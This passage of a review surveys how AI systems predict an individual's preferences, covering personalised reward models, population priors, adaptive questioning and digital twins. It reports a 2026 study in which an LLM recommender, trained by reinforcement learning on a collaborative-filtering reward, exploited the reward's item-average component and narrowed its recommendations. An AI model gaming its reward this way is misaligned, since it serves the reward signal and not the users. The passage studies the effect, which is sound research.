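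Bad predictions may also change who is left in the data. In the mathematical model in *Stay or Stray* (2026), people use a system less when it suits them badly, and once the majority's share of users passes a certain threshold, the minority leaves entirely. A population prior later drawn from that system would contain almost no trace of the minority's tastes.

### When the item average takes over

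A system can make good personal predictions and still give people much the same recommendations. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on Amazon purchase histories to recommend products. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, using a fixed collaborative-filtering model's score for each suggested product as the reward.

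After the second stage, the number of different items among the language model's top recommendations to 15,750 buyers of beauty products fell from 1,317 to 837. Its accuracy, the share of buyers whose next purchase was among its top ten suggestions, barely changed, going from 8.51% to 8.43%. For sports products, the number of different items fell from 840 to 169. When the rewards were random, the number hardly fell, so the further training alone does not explain the drop.

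The scoring model also had enough personal information. When it ranked the beauty products itself, it put 3,407 different items first across buyers, and its accuracy was 6.95%, compared with 1.30% when every buyer got the same ranking based on average scores.

To find the cause, the researchers split each score into two parts. One was the item's average score across 4,000 purchase histories, which is the same for every buyer. The other was the difference between that average and the item's score for a particular buyer. They then trained the language model on each part separately.

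| Reward (beauty products) | Different items ranked first | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 1,317 | 8.51% |
| Full score | 837 | 8.43% |
| Item average only | 32 | 3.18% |
| Personal part only | 1,830 | 8.13% |

The item average clearly contributes to the narrowing, though the experiment doesn't show how much. A likely reason is that an item with a high average earns a good reward whoever the buyer is, so training repeatedly pushes the model toward it. The personal parts push in different directions for different buyers and partly cancel out.

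Removing the average lowered accuracy in this setting from 8.43% to 8.13%, although it raised accuracy in the other three settings the researchers tested. Accuracy rose from 3.15% to 3.92% for beauty buyers whose next purchase was moderately popular, but fell for those who next bought the most popular items.

A reviewer judging a lost option should use the average, because what most people would pay to keep a lease is evidence about what the principal lost. The personal part shows only whether she probably values it more or less than they do. The reviewer should report the two parts separately, because a predicted value of 3.65 looks like a finding about the principal even though 3.4 of it would have been the same for anyone.

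## Personalised reward models: accuracy for users with uncommon preferences

Collaborative filtering gives no estimate for a letter that only one person received, because nobody else has rated it. A reward model is a program that predicts which of two texts a person will prefer. It can score the letter because it works from the text. AI companies use reward models to train chatbots or to choose the best of several draft replies.

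Most reward models score a response the same way for every user. A personalised reward model adjusts the scores to the individual, and a reviewer might hope to use one to estimate how much a principal would mind losing a message. The experiments so far compare chatbot replies rather than losses, but they show how much more accurate predictions are when they use a person's own record instead of average preferences, and which people benefit.

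### From comparisons to scores

A training example consists of a prompt, two replies and the person's choice between them. Researchers usually learn scores from such examples with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the logit model with only two options. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies, then

P(the person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

For example, if A's score is 3 higher, the person picks A 95% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the choices in the data are as probable as possible.

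A reward model that gives each reply a single score for all users averages out their disagreements. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal reply to a casual one and another who prefers the reverse. A shared model learns to score the two replies about equally, even though each user prefers one of them.

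### Shared directions and personal weights

Two methods from 2025, LoRe and PReF, split the reward into a part that all users share and a part specific to each user.

1. A language model turns the prompt and reply into a long list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. A few reward directions, the same for everyone, turn the embedding into a few scores. One direction might measure how concise the reply is, and another how formal.
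3. Each user has a weight for every direction. The reward is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by the user's weight for it.

In symbols, the reward that user u gets from reply y to prompt x is

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u,

where e is the embedding, the columns of V are the reward directions and w_u is the list of weights. This is matrix factorisation with loadings calculated from the text, so even a reply that nobody has judged has loadings.

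Suppose reply A scores 2 for concision and 0 for formality, and reply B scores 0 and 1. A user with weights of 0.8 for concision and 0.2 for formality gets a reward of 1.6 from A and 0.2 from B, so the model gives an 80% chance that they prefer A. For a user with those weights swapped, the rewards are 0.4 and 0.8, and the chance is 40%.

LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. It can represent a user who is indifferent to concision, but it can represent one who dislikes concision only if another direction rewards length.

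Variational preference learning, from 2024, uses a neural network called an encoder instead of fitting weights directly. The encoder takes some of a user's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over the tastes that user might have, which the model uses to score replies. According to Lee and colleagues, this method treats each user in isolation, and the distribution can stop reflecting users' choices at all when they have given little feedback.

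### Fitting a new user

LoRe and PReF add a new user by keeping the reward directions fixed and searching for the weights that make that user's choices most probable. With only a few comparisons, those weights can be badly wrong. A common remedy is to penalise weights far from the population's, which is another form of shrinkage.

Suppose replies differ only in length, and the average person gives brevity a weight of 1. When two replies differ by one unit, that person picks the shorter one 73% of the time. A new user picks the longer reply in four comparisons out of five. Based on her choices alone, the estimated chance that she will pick the shorter reply next time is 20%. The table shows the estimate after shrinkage, if weights in the population are normally distributed around 1.

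| Her comparisons so far (80% for the longer reply) | Weights have a standard deviation of 0.5 | Weights have a standard deviation of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| 5 | 62% | 44% |
| 50 | 33% | 24% |

If people differ little, the model still predicts after five comparisons that she will prefer the shorter reply. That prediction would be right for most people with her record. But if she prefers longer replies 80% of the time, the model will be wrong about her four times out of five until it has data on more of her choices.

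### How much the personal part adds

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, measured how much personal weights improve predictions. They split each user's weights into two parts:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u.

The population part, w̄, is the same for everyone, and δ_u is the difference between user u's weights and w̄. Training fits both at once, with a separate penalty on the size of each. Unlike LoRe, the method allows negative weights. Setting every δ_u to zero after training leaves only the shared population direction, and any drop in accuracy measures how much the personal parts contributed.

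The researchers used two datasets of real people's choices. PRISM has feedback from 1,500 participants in 75 countries on value-laden prompts, and Community Alignment covers 15,000 people in five countries. They used 200 Community Alignment users with English-language data and a median of 225 comparisons each. They also used 1,029 PRISM users, who had far less data each, with a median of 15 comparisons per user in the test set. The embeddings came from an existing reward model, whose own scores served as the baseline.

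On Community Alignment, the baseline predicted 64% of new choices correctly, Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 67%, and LoRe about 61%. LoRe scored 99.5% on its training data, which it had largely memorised.

The improvement over the baseline came entirely from the population part. Removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. The personal parts still added nothing when the researchers removed the penalty on them, or when they looked only at the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons. On both datasets, the direction fitted to a user predicted that user's choices no better than one fitted to another user chosen at random.

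Eldagla and colleagues also tested new users. They fitted the shared parts to 140 people, froze those parts, and learned only a personal part for each of 60 others. The existing reward model scored 63.8% for these 60.

| Comparisons from each new user | Population direction | Adapted to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

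Adaptation never beat the population direction. Of the four shortfalls, the two at 5 and 25 comparisons are no larger than the variation between runs, and the other two are only modestly larger. These results are therefore stronger evidence that adaptation did not help than that it did harm.

The choice of population made much more difference. In a separate run, the direction fitted to Community Alignment predicted 70.5% of that dataset's choices, while the direction fitted to PRISM predicted only 59.8%, less than the existing reward model's 63.6%. When the researchers split the Community Alignment users into two halves, a direction fitted to either half worked almost equally well for the other. The two datasets have different prompts and replies, so differences between their users may not fully explain the gap between the two directions. Even so, a population prior that works well for one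 group can be worse than a general-purpose model for another.

### Could the method have missed real differences?

A method might find no personal differences only because it cannot detect them, so Eldagla and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose tastes they had chosen. Each of the 60 users liked some qualities in a reply and disliked others. For 37% of the pairs of replies, at least one user preferred the first reply and another preferred the second.

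A single direction for everyone predicted 52% of these users' choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. On average over four runs, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. The method was worse at recovering exactly what each person wanted, since it matched about half of the users to someone else's true direction.

The researchers also planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users. With about 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it. That preference was strong, at half the size of the typical difference between two replies' embeddings. So 15 comparisons can reveal a stark difference in taste, but they might not reveal a subtle one.

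Eldagla and colleagues say their null result means that this method could not recover individual preferences from these data, not that such preferences are absent. Real preferences may be weaker than the planted ones, or may depend on features that the embeddings represent differently. All the embeddings came from one reward model trained to predict general preferences, so the embeddings may have lost some of what people disagree about.

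Accuracy could also have improved a lot for a few people without changing the average much. If it rose by four points for ten of the 200 users and stayed the same for everyone else, the average would rise by 0.2 points, which is about as much as it varies between runs. The researchers looked separately at users with a lot of data, but a reviewer would also want results for users with uncommon preferences.

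### The bug behind LoRe's earlier figures

The LoRe paper had reported much higher accuracy than Eldagla and colleagues obtained. The difference came from LoRe's released code, which stored each chosen reply as plain text but each rejected reply as a list, so the rejected reply reached the model inside square brackets and quotation marks. The model could identify the rejected reply by its punctuation in both the training and test data.

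When the researchers formatted both replies the same way, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, the same as the existing reward model's. They report, citing private correspondence with LoRe's creators, that the bug had affected the published figures. They also fixed a second error, in which the code used a column from an internal layer of the network instead of the existing model's reward direction.

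Because of these errors, the earlier figures are no longer good evidence that LoRe learns what individuals want, and the corrected results give little sign that it does. Neither error is a flaw in the idea of combining shared directions with personal weights.

### When most other users want something else

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like caveats, a shared model will learn to be direct, while a personalised one can satisfy both groups.

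*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate personalised reward models are for users with uncommon preferences, using only simulated users. In the first dataset, Personal-LLM, each of 100 users chose between replies according to a random mixture of ten existing reward models. The researchers measured how often the other users would have made the same choices as each user, and called the 15% of users with the least agreement the minority.

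In the second dataset, DSP, each of 500 users preferred one of five styles of reply. Of these users, 60% preferred the academic style and 25% the business style. The entertainment, literary and plain styles had 5% each, and these three groups formed the minority. Every user in both datasets supplied 20 comparisons for training.

| Model | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
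|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, not personalised | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF with extra weight on minority users | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Variational preference learning was no better for the minority in Personal-LLM than guessing at random between two replies, which is right 50% of the time. For the minority in DSP, it was right only 31% of the time, so it usually predicted the reply they liked less.

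The model can score this low because it learned what most users like. For a user who likes literary replies, DSP pairs a literary reply with one in any of the other four styles. A model that ranks styles only by popularity would get the comparisons with academic and business replies wrong and, on average, half of the others right. Its accuracy would be 25% for the minority, close to the 31% that variational preference learning achieved, and about 93% for the majority.

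Personalisation can help these users. P-RLHF, which learns an embedding for each user and adds it to the model's input, more than doubled the minority's accuracy in DSP. Gârbacea's claim holds for P-RLHF but not for variational preference learning, which was slightly worse than the unpersonalised model for both groups.

### How PAFO works

Zhao and colleagues argue that users with common preferences dominate training because they supply more examples that agree with one another. PAFO counters this in three steps.

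1. Train one personalised model on everybody's choices. This model favours the majority.
2. Make a copy for each minority group and continue training it on that group's choices alone.
3. Train a single final model to reproduce, for each comparison, the difference in score that the relevant group's model gives. It also learns from the users' actual choices.

The group models were much more accurate for their own users and much less accurate for everyone else. In DSP, a minority model scored 82.7% for the minority but 49.4% for the majority. PAFO had a smaller gain for the minority but kept the majority's accuracy at 78.7%. It requires users' group labels during training, but not afterwards.

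PAFO had the highest minority accuracy in both datasets, but its lead over simpler methods was modest. In Personal-LLM, the minority consists of 15 users with 20 test comparisons each. PAFO got 225 of the 300 comparisons right, while the model that gave minority users more weight got 220. In DSP, which has a larger minority, PAFO beat that model by about two percentage points for both the minority and the majority.

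Zhao and colleagues also varied how many of a user's past choices they gave the model. The first example helped much more than the second, which suggests that even a very short personal record can be valuable when people differ sharply. The researchers acknowledge that they did no human evaluation and assumed preferences stay the same over time. All the test users had supplied training data, so the results don't show how well PAFO would work for a new user.

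### Real users and simulated users

The two sets of experiments seem to disagree about whether personal data help, but they used very different people.

| Dataset | Users | Comparisons per user | Gain over a model that treats everyone alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 200 real | 225 (median) | None measurable |
| PRISM | 1,029 real | About 15 for testing | None measurable |
| Users with planted tastes | 60 simulated | 240 | 39 points |
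| Personal-LLM, minority | 100 simulated, 15 of them in the minority | 20 for training | 18 points with PAFO; a 6-point loss with variational preference learning |
| DSP, minority | 500 simulated, 75 of them in the minority | 20 for training | 43 points with PAFO; a 1-point loss with variational preference learning |

The real users of Community Alignment supplied about ten times as many comparisons as the simulated users of DSP, yet gained nothing, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that the researchers built large, consistent differences into the simulated users. A DSP user who prefers literary replies prefers them whatever the question, while a real person may want a short answer about train times and a long one about a medical diagnosis.

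The simulations show that, for a principal with strong, uncommon preferences, a method that has learned mainly from the majority can be worse than having no information about that person's preferences. They don't show how many such people exist. The experiments with real users suggest that personal data will often add little for the average principal, at least when used in this way.

### Other results from 2026

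Lee and colleagues report a gain in accuracy on real users with Variational Reward Factorization. This method represents each user's tastes as a bell-shaped distribution that is wider when the user has made few or inconsistent choices, and it gives less weight to uncertain predictions. On PRISM, it predicted 61.8% of choices correctly, compared with 60.1% for an unpersonalised model, 60.0% for LoRe and 59.2% for variational preference learning.

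It is hard to tell how much of that 1.7-point gain came from knowing the user. When the researchers replaced their method of handling uncertainty with the standard Bradley–Terry method, accuracy fell to 58.2%, below the unpersonalised model's. The personalised model's lead over the next-best method was also largest when it had seen only one comparison from the user, which is hardly enough to learn a person's tastes. Predicting one user's choices from another user's record, as Eldagla and colleagues did, would be a more direct test.

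The treatment of uncertainty may be useful to a reviewer, who needs to know how far to trust a prediction when deciding whether to ask the principal, even if personalisation has hardly improved the prediction. On PRISM, the average gap between the probabilities the model gave and how often it was right fell from 8.4 points without personalisation to 2.7 with it.

In a version of Personal-LLM with very diverse simulated users, PReF was right 94.4% of the time for users in its training data but only 81.1% of the time for new users. An unpersonalised model was right 90.5% of the time for the same new users, so fitting personal weights made predictions for them worse.

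*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions from different people, each paired with what that person wanted from an answer. For each question, a language model wrote one reply that met those wants and another that avoided meeting them. The best reward model picked the right reply for 72% to 76% of questions, depending on the topic, without seeing anything about the person. The personalised models scored between 49% and 68%, but several of them rely on having more than one question per user, and the benchmark has only one.

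The high score without personal information suggests, as Ma and colleagues also explain, that what one person wants from an answer is often what most people would want. Part of the score may also reflect general quality, because human raters gave the rejected replies somewhat lower marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. Adding a person's raw history to the input made predictions worse. Turning the history into a list of what the person would probably want from this answer removed that harm and often made predictions better than they were with no history.

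### When personalisation can succeed

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) tries to explain such mixed results mathematically. It assumes that rewards consist of shared directions and personal weights, and examines when a system that learns from its users' choices will stop giving them the wrong replies. It measures failure by regret, the reward a user loses when the system's top-ranked reply is not the best one for them.

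He answers that users must differ in enough ways. In a simple case, their weights have to cover every reward direction. Suppose there are two directions, concision and warmth, and every user gives both equal weight. Their choices reveal a reply's combined concision and warmth, but not how much of each it has. Their data would then be little help for a new user who wants only warmth.

Kang proves that when users are diverse enough, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. Without that diversity, he says, worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. The diversity only has to cover differences that could change which reply is best for someone.

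The proof also assumes that every user has a single best reply to each prompt, which beats all the others by at least some minimum margin. This and the other background assumptions may already guarantee diversity. Kang's result for data collected in advance relies only on these assumptions and not on diversity. It implies that any model recommending the wrong replies must also predict noticeably different choices, so enough data would eventually rule it out. If the assumptions do guarantee diversity, the claim that diversity is necessary has no cases to apply to.

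The theorem is also of little help when users have made few comparisons. Kang's simulation had ten diverse users and ran for 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 comparisons per user. Regret levelled off early in the run, as the theorem predicts, but real users may supply only a dozen or so comparisons. A single unusual user can also make a population diverse enough for the theorem to apply, yet supply too little data to learn from.

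Whether data can show which options' values rise and fall together also depends on the form of the data. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if the values people place on the options follow a joint normal distribution, the share of people who prefer each option in every pair is not enough to recover this pattern, but the share who choose each option from every set of three is enough.

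The share of people who prefer each item in a pair doesn't determine how much people lose when an option is removed. Suppose people can keep one of three items, two scans of the same lease and a photograph, and are evenly split between the items in every pair. If the three values are independent and equally variable, each item is the favourite of a third of people, and losing one scan lowers the value of what people keep by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. If instead anyone who values one scan values the other almost equally, half of people choose the photograph, a quarter choose each scan, and losing one scan lowers that value by almost nothing.

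If a person's tastes stay the same, several comparisons from that person can supply the missing information by showing how they rank all three items. A mail provider that recorded only how often people preferred one kind of message to another could not tell a duplicate message from an irreplaceable one.

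## Predicting a new user's choices: population priors and digital twins

An agent that books travel for a new client must decide whether to pay extra for a ticket she can cancel. The cheaper ticket takes away the option to cancel, which she may never have mentioned. The decision depends on how much money she would give up to keep that option, so comparisons of chatbot replies don't help much. Market researchers estimate such trade-offs with hierarchical Bayesian choice models, which start from what other people would pay and revise the estimate after each choice the person makes.

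### Updating a population prior with one choice

Each person has a weight for every attribute of an alternative, such as its price, the travel time and the right to cancel. The weighted sum of the attributes is the predictable value v in the logit model. The full model is called hierarchical because it has a second level, which describes how the weights vary between people:

βᵢ ~ N(μ, Σ).

Here βᵢ is person i's list of weights, μ is the list of average weights in the population, and Σ records how much each weight varies and which ones rise and fall together. Researchers estimate μ and Σ from many people's choices, and the resulting distribution is the population prior for anyone new. Bayes' rule then updates it:

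new probability of some weights ∝ old probability × probability of her choices if she had those weights.

A simplified example uses three kinds of traveller instead of a normal distribution. Suppose the right to cancel is worth nothing to half of travellers, $40 to 30% of them and $80 to the remaining 20%, an average of $28. A new client pays $40 extra for a ticket with this right. If 1/λ is $20, someone who values the right at v dollars would do this with probability σ((v − 40)/20).

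| Value of the right | Share of travellers | Chance of paying $40 for it | Share × chance | Probability after the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 11.9% | 0.060 | 15% |
| $40 | 30% | 50.0% | 0.150 | 39% |
| $80 | 20% | 88.1% | 0.176 | 46% |

The products add up to 0.386, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The estimate of what the right is worth to her rises from $28 to $52. If she had bought the cheaper ticket, the estimate would have fallen to $13.

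The prior also limits what the model can learn. If the right is worth $300 to her because she looks after a sick parent, no number of purchases will raise the estimate above $80. A normal distribution allows any value but gives extreme ones very low probability, so the model needs to see enough of her choices before it estimates one.

One purchase can change the estimate for an option she has never faced, and Σ determines by how much. Suppose the amounts people would pay for the ticket and for a changeable hotel booking vary equally from person to person and have a correlation of 0.5. If the relationship is linear, the $24 rise in the estimate for the ticket raises the estimate for the hotel booking by $12.

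### Using a language model when there are no population data

A hierarchical model needs earlier choices by other people on a similar task, which a new product doesn't have. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, used a language model in place of those choices. They described the task to the model and, in one version, the user's age, income and similar details, then asked it for the user's trade-offs in familiar units, such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. If the answer is 30 francs, a minute of travel counts against an option as much as half a franc of cost.

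The researchers put a normal distribution around the language model's guesses and updated it as the user made choices. They set its width themselves because the ranges the model gave as plausible were far too narrow. They had to make those ranges about 16 times wider before the resulting prior adjusted to choices as quickly as their own.

They tested the method on seven datasets, with 100 users from each. The London data record real trips, and the other six come from surveys in which people chose between hypothetical alternatives. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted a user's choice without using any of that user's other choices. The uninformed prior centres every weight on zero, so it doesn't include even the assumption that people dislike paying more.

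| Dataset | Uninformed prior | Language model, task only | Language model, with user details | Population model, with user details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| London trips | 21.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
| Cars, US | 33.6% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
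| Beer | 35.1% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

When the language model was given user details, its prior beat the uninformed one by 5 to 40 percentage points. The 40-point gain, on the London trips, slightly overstates the benefit because the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing on those trips. The gain over random guessing was about 37 points.

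The population model was more accurate by another 6 to 16 points. Combining the language model's guesses with the population model's Σ changed accuracy before the first choice by at most two points, so the difference came mainly from the central guesses.

Adding user details lowered the language model's accuracy in four of the seven datasets, but only the credit card drop was statistically significant. The same details lowered the population model's accuracy by at most 0.4 points. The language model may therefore have given more weight to age and income than people's choices justified, which is a risk for anyone who differs from what their demographics suggest.

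### How much the language model's prior is worth

Arcanjo and colleagues also estimated how many people would have to be surveyed for a population model to predict better than the language model. Measured by log-loss, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, it took between about 6 and 38 people. Measured by accuracy, it took about six at most, except for beer, where it took about 65, with an uncertainty range of 19 to 432. If these results carry over to inboxes, a mail provider that surveyed a few dozen users about old messages would probably have a better prior than a language model could provide.

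The user's own choices soon mattered more than the language model's guesses. After one observed choice, the prior based on those guesses was no longer more accurate than an uninformed prior for London trips, electric cars and beer. The method's accuracy on London trips rose from 62% to 81% after three observed choices. Asking the language model to predict the next choice directly from the past ones was never significantly better than updating with Bayes' rule, and was up to 18 points less accurate.

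Knowing which tastes go together became more important as choices accumulated. After 11 credit-card choices, the method was right 70.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for a population model without user details. Combining the language model's initial guesses with the population model's Σ raised the method's accuracy to 77.5%. Without that Σ, the method initially assumes that all the weights are independent, so it would not be able to infer anything about a client's taste in hotels from their choice of ticket.

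These figures are averages over 100 users, so they don't show how well the method worked for people with unusual trade-offs, whom a confident prior could harm most.

### Asking about some preferences and inferring the rest

An agent that has no record of a user's choices can also ask questions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system that asks about a few preferences and infers the others.

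1. It learns from other people's complete preference profiles how their preferences vary together.
2. It asks the new user the question whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about her.
3. It updates its estimates by Bayes' rule and chooses the next question, up to a limit of five.
4. It predicts her whole profile, including criteria it never asked about, and a language model uses the profile to write a reply.

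In one example, two users answer a question from CAPE about whether they want a conversational tone. One strongly does, so she gets a question about humour next. The other strongly doesn't, so he gets one about formal definitions, which people who dislike a casual tone often want.

The researchers tested CAPE on simulated users with four kinds of question. CAPE considered 15 criteria for each task, but a user cared about only two to four of them on average. If a user cares about three, asking about five criteria at random will find one of the three on average. A language model judged how well each reply matched the user's preferences, on a scale where 0% is a reply written without any information about those preferences and 100% is one written from the user's full profile.

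| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population average, no questions | 73.2% | 74.3% | 82.1% | 72.4% |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning, five questions | 71.4% | 76.2% | 71.3% | 55.2% |
| CAPE, five questions | 77.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% | 78.2% |

Knowing what people usually want gave about three quarters of the possible benefit without asking the user any questions. CAPE's five questions added four to six percentage points, about one point each. The language model trained to ask questions did worse than relying on the population average in three of the four subjects. In mathematics, it asked every user the same questions regardless of their answers.

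Most of CAPE's gain came from what it inferred from the answers. When the researchers removed its information about how preferences go together, its score stayed close to the population average regardless of the number of questions. Choosing questions carefully rather than at random reduced the number needed by only about a sixth.

Like collaborative filtering, this method can estimate the value of a lost option only if other people's profiles include it. Bose and colleagues dropped criteria that fewer than three users cared about, so their results leave out the rarest preferences. Real users may also be less consistent than simulated ones.

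### What a question costs compared with a wrong guess

The CAPE experiments limit the number of questions but don't assign a penalty to each one, so they can't show whether a gain of one point is worth interrupting the user. That depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do.

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to delete a folder. If the principal doesn't need the folder, deleting it is worth $2 to her. If she does need it, losing it costs her $200. Asking her takes $1 worth of her time and attention, and her answer would tell the agent for certain whether she needs it.

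| Chance that she needs the folder | Expected cost of deleting | Expected cost of keeping | Cost of asking | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $120.00 | $0.80 | $1.00 | Keep it |
| 5% | $10.00 | $1.90 | $1.00 | Ask |
| 0.1% | $0.20 | $2.00 | $1.00 | Delete it |

The agent should ask only when it expects both guesses to cost more than the question. If it has no record for this principal, it has to estimate the chance in the first column from data on other people. If one user in a thousand needs such a folder, deleting it without asking costs a thousand users $200 in total, while asking them all would cost $1,000. But the whole $200 falls on one person, who had no chance to object. A population prior therefore affects who gets asked as well as what the agent guesses.

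A badly chosen question can also make the reply worse, besides interrupting the user. Bose and colleagues cite a benchmark in which 29% of leading models' attempts to learn a user's preferences led to replies that suited the user less well than a generic reply.

### Digital twins

Choice models and CAPE can only weigh attributes that someone has listed in advance. A digital twin is a language model that is given data about a person and answers new questions as that person would. A reviewer could ask it about anything, including whether the person would miss a particular letter.

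Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested digital twins of 1,784 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions on topics including their personality, abilities and economic preferences. The people and their twins then answered the same questions in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

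The researchers measured accuracy by dividing the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.833. They also measured whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did so too.

| Information in the twin | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
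|---|---|---|
| None: random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None: language model's usual answers | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All personal data | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins built from hundreds of a person's answers were not significantly more accurate than twins built from 14 demographic facts, but their predictions correlated better with people's real answers. Correlation can improve without any gain in accuracy. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who answer 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might predict 3 for both, while twins with all the data might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, but only the twins with all the data show which person gave the higher answer.

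Even so, a correlation of 0.197 is weak. It means the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people. For an outcome with that correlation, predictions from the twins' answers would have a typical error only about 2% smaller than predicting the group's average for everyone, even after the best linear correction.

The twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. Good predictions can vary less than the real values, as pooled batting averages do. With a correlation of 0.2 between predictions and real answers, squared error is smallest when the predictions vary only a fifth as much as the answers. But the twins' answers shrank toward the language model's usual answers instead of the human average. Their average answer to a question differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, and a typical twin was closer to the language model without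 personal data than to its own human counterpart.

The digital twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.

The personal data was part of the problem. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on everyone's personal data and up to 650 other participants' answers to the same new question. Its correlation with people's answers stayed below 0.29, so a person's 500 earlier answers didn't reveal much about the new ones. The twins matched the model's correlation when it was trained on about 180 people, and its accuracy when it was trained on about 75. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) studied twins of the same group of people and reports that none of the other methods it tested for reading the full survey transcripts matched both rounds of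 human answers better than a plain transcript did.

### Why another study reported 85%

A better-known result seems to contradict these findings. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* describes interview-based simulations of about 1,000 people that reproduced their survey answers "85% as accurately" as the people themselves did two weeks later. The 85% is the ratio of the simulations' accuracy to the people's own consistency, not the share of answers the simulations got right.

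The research behind that figure has since had a major revision and now uses a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5 (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*). The researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then predicted their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the person's answer exactly. The last column below divides each score by the participants' own consistency.

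| Source of the prediction | Correct answers | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75% on the relative measure, so a score of 85% is less impressive than it sounds. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports a similar baseline for an earlier version of the study, where demographics alone scored 74% and interviews 83%. A fairer test is how much of the gap between the most common answer's score and the consistency of people's own answers a method closes. Personal data still gives a substantial gain by this test. In the new version, interviews close half of the gap, and interviews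 combined with surveys close two thirds.

The reported correlations also measure different things. For each question, Peng and colleagues correlated the twins' answers with the real answers across people, which shows whether the twins capture differences between people. The original version of the interview study correlated each person's answers with the simulation's across many questions. That figure can be high even if the simulation has no information about the individual, because nearly everyone agrees with some statements and hardly anyone agrees with others. A reviewer who wants to know whether Yue values old e-mail more than other people do needs the correlation across people.

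On a personality test in the revised study, simulations based on demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with people's scores, but their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale. Predicting the sample average for everyone would have produced the same average error.

The studies also differed in how closely their questions related to the personal data. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. The funhouse-mirror studies used new situations that often had little to do with the personal data. They also relied mainly on an older language model, GPT-4.1, although trying several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not raise the average correlation above 0.232.

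Some of the improvement in the interview study seems real. Its simulations based on demographics matched the language model's generic answers 75% of the time and the actual person's answers only 61%. Those based on interviews and surveys matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the person's 73%. A short record was often enough, since removing 80% of each interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

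Personal data did not improve predictions of the choices people made for real money. In five economic games, the simulations with the most personal data had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone and 0.21 for people's own choices on a retest. These games may be more relevant than an attitude survey to what someone would give up to keep an option.

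### Twins that are too sensible

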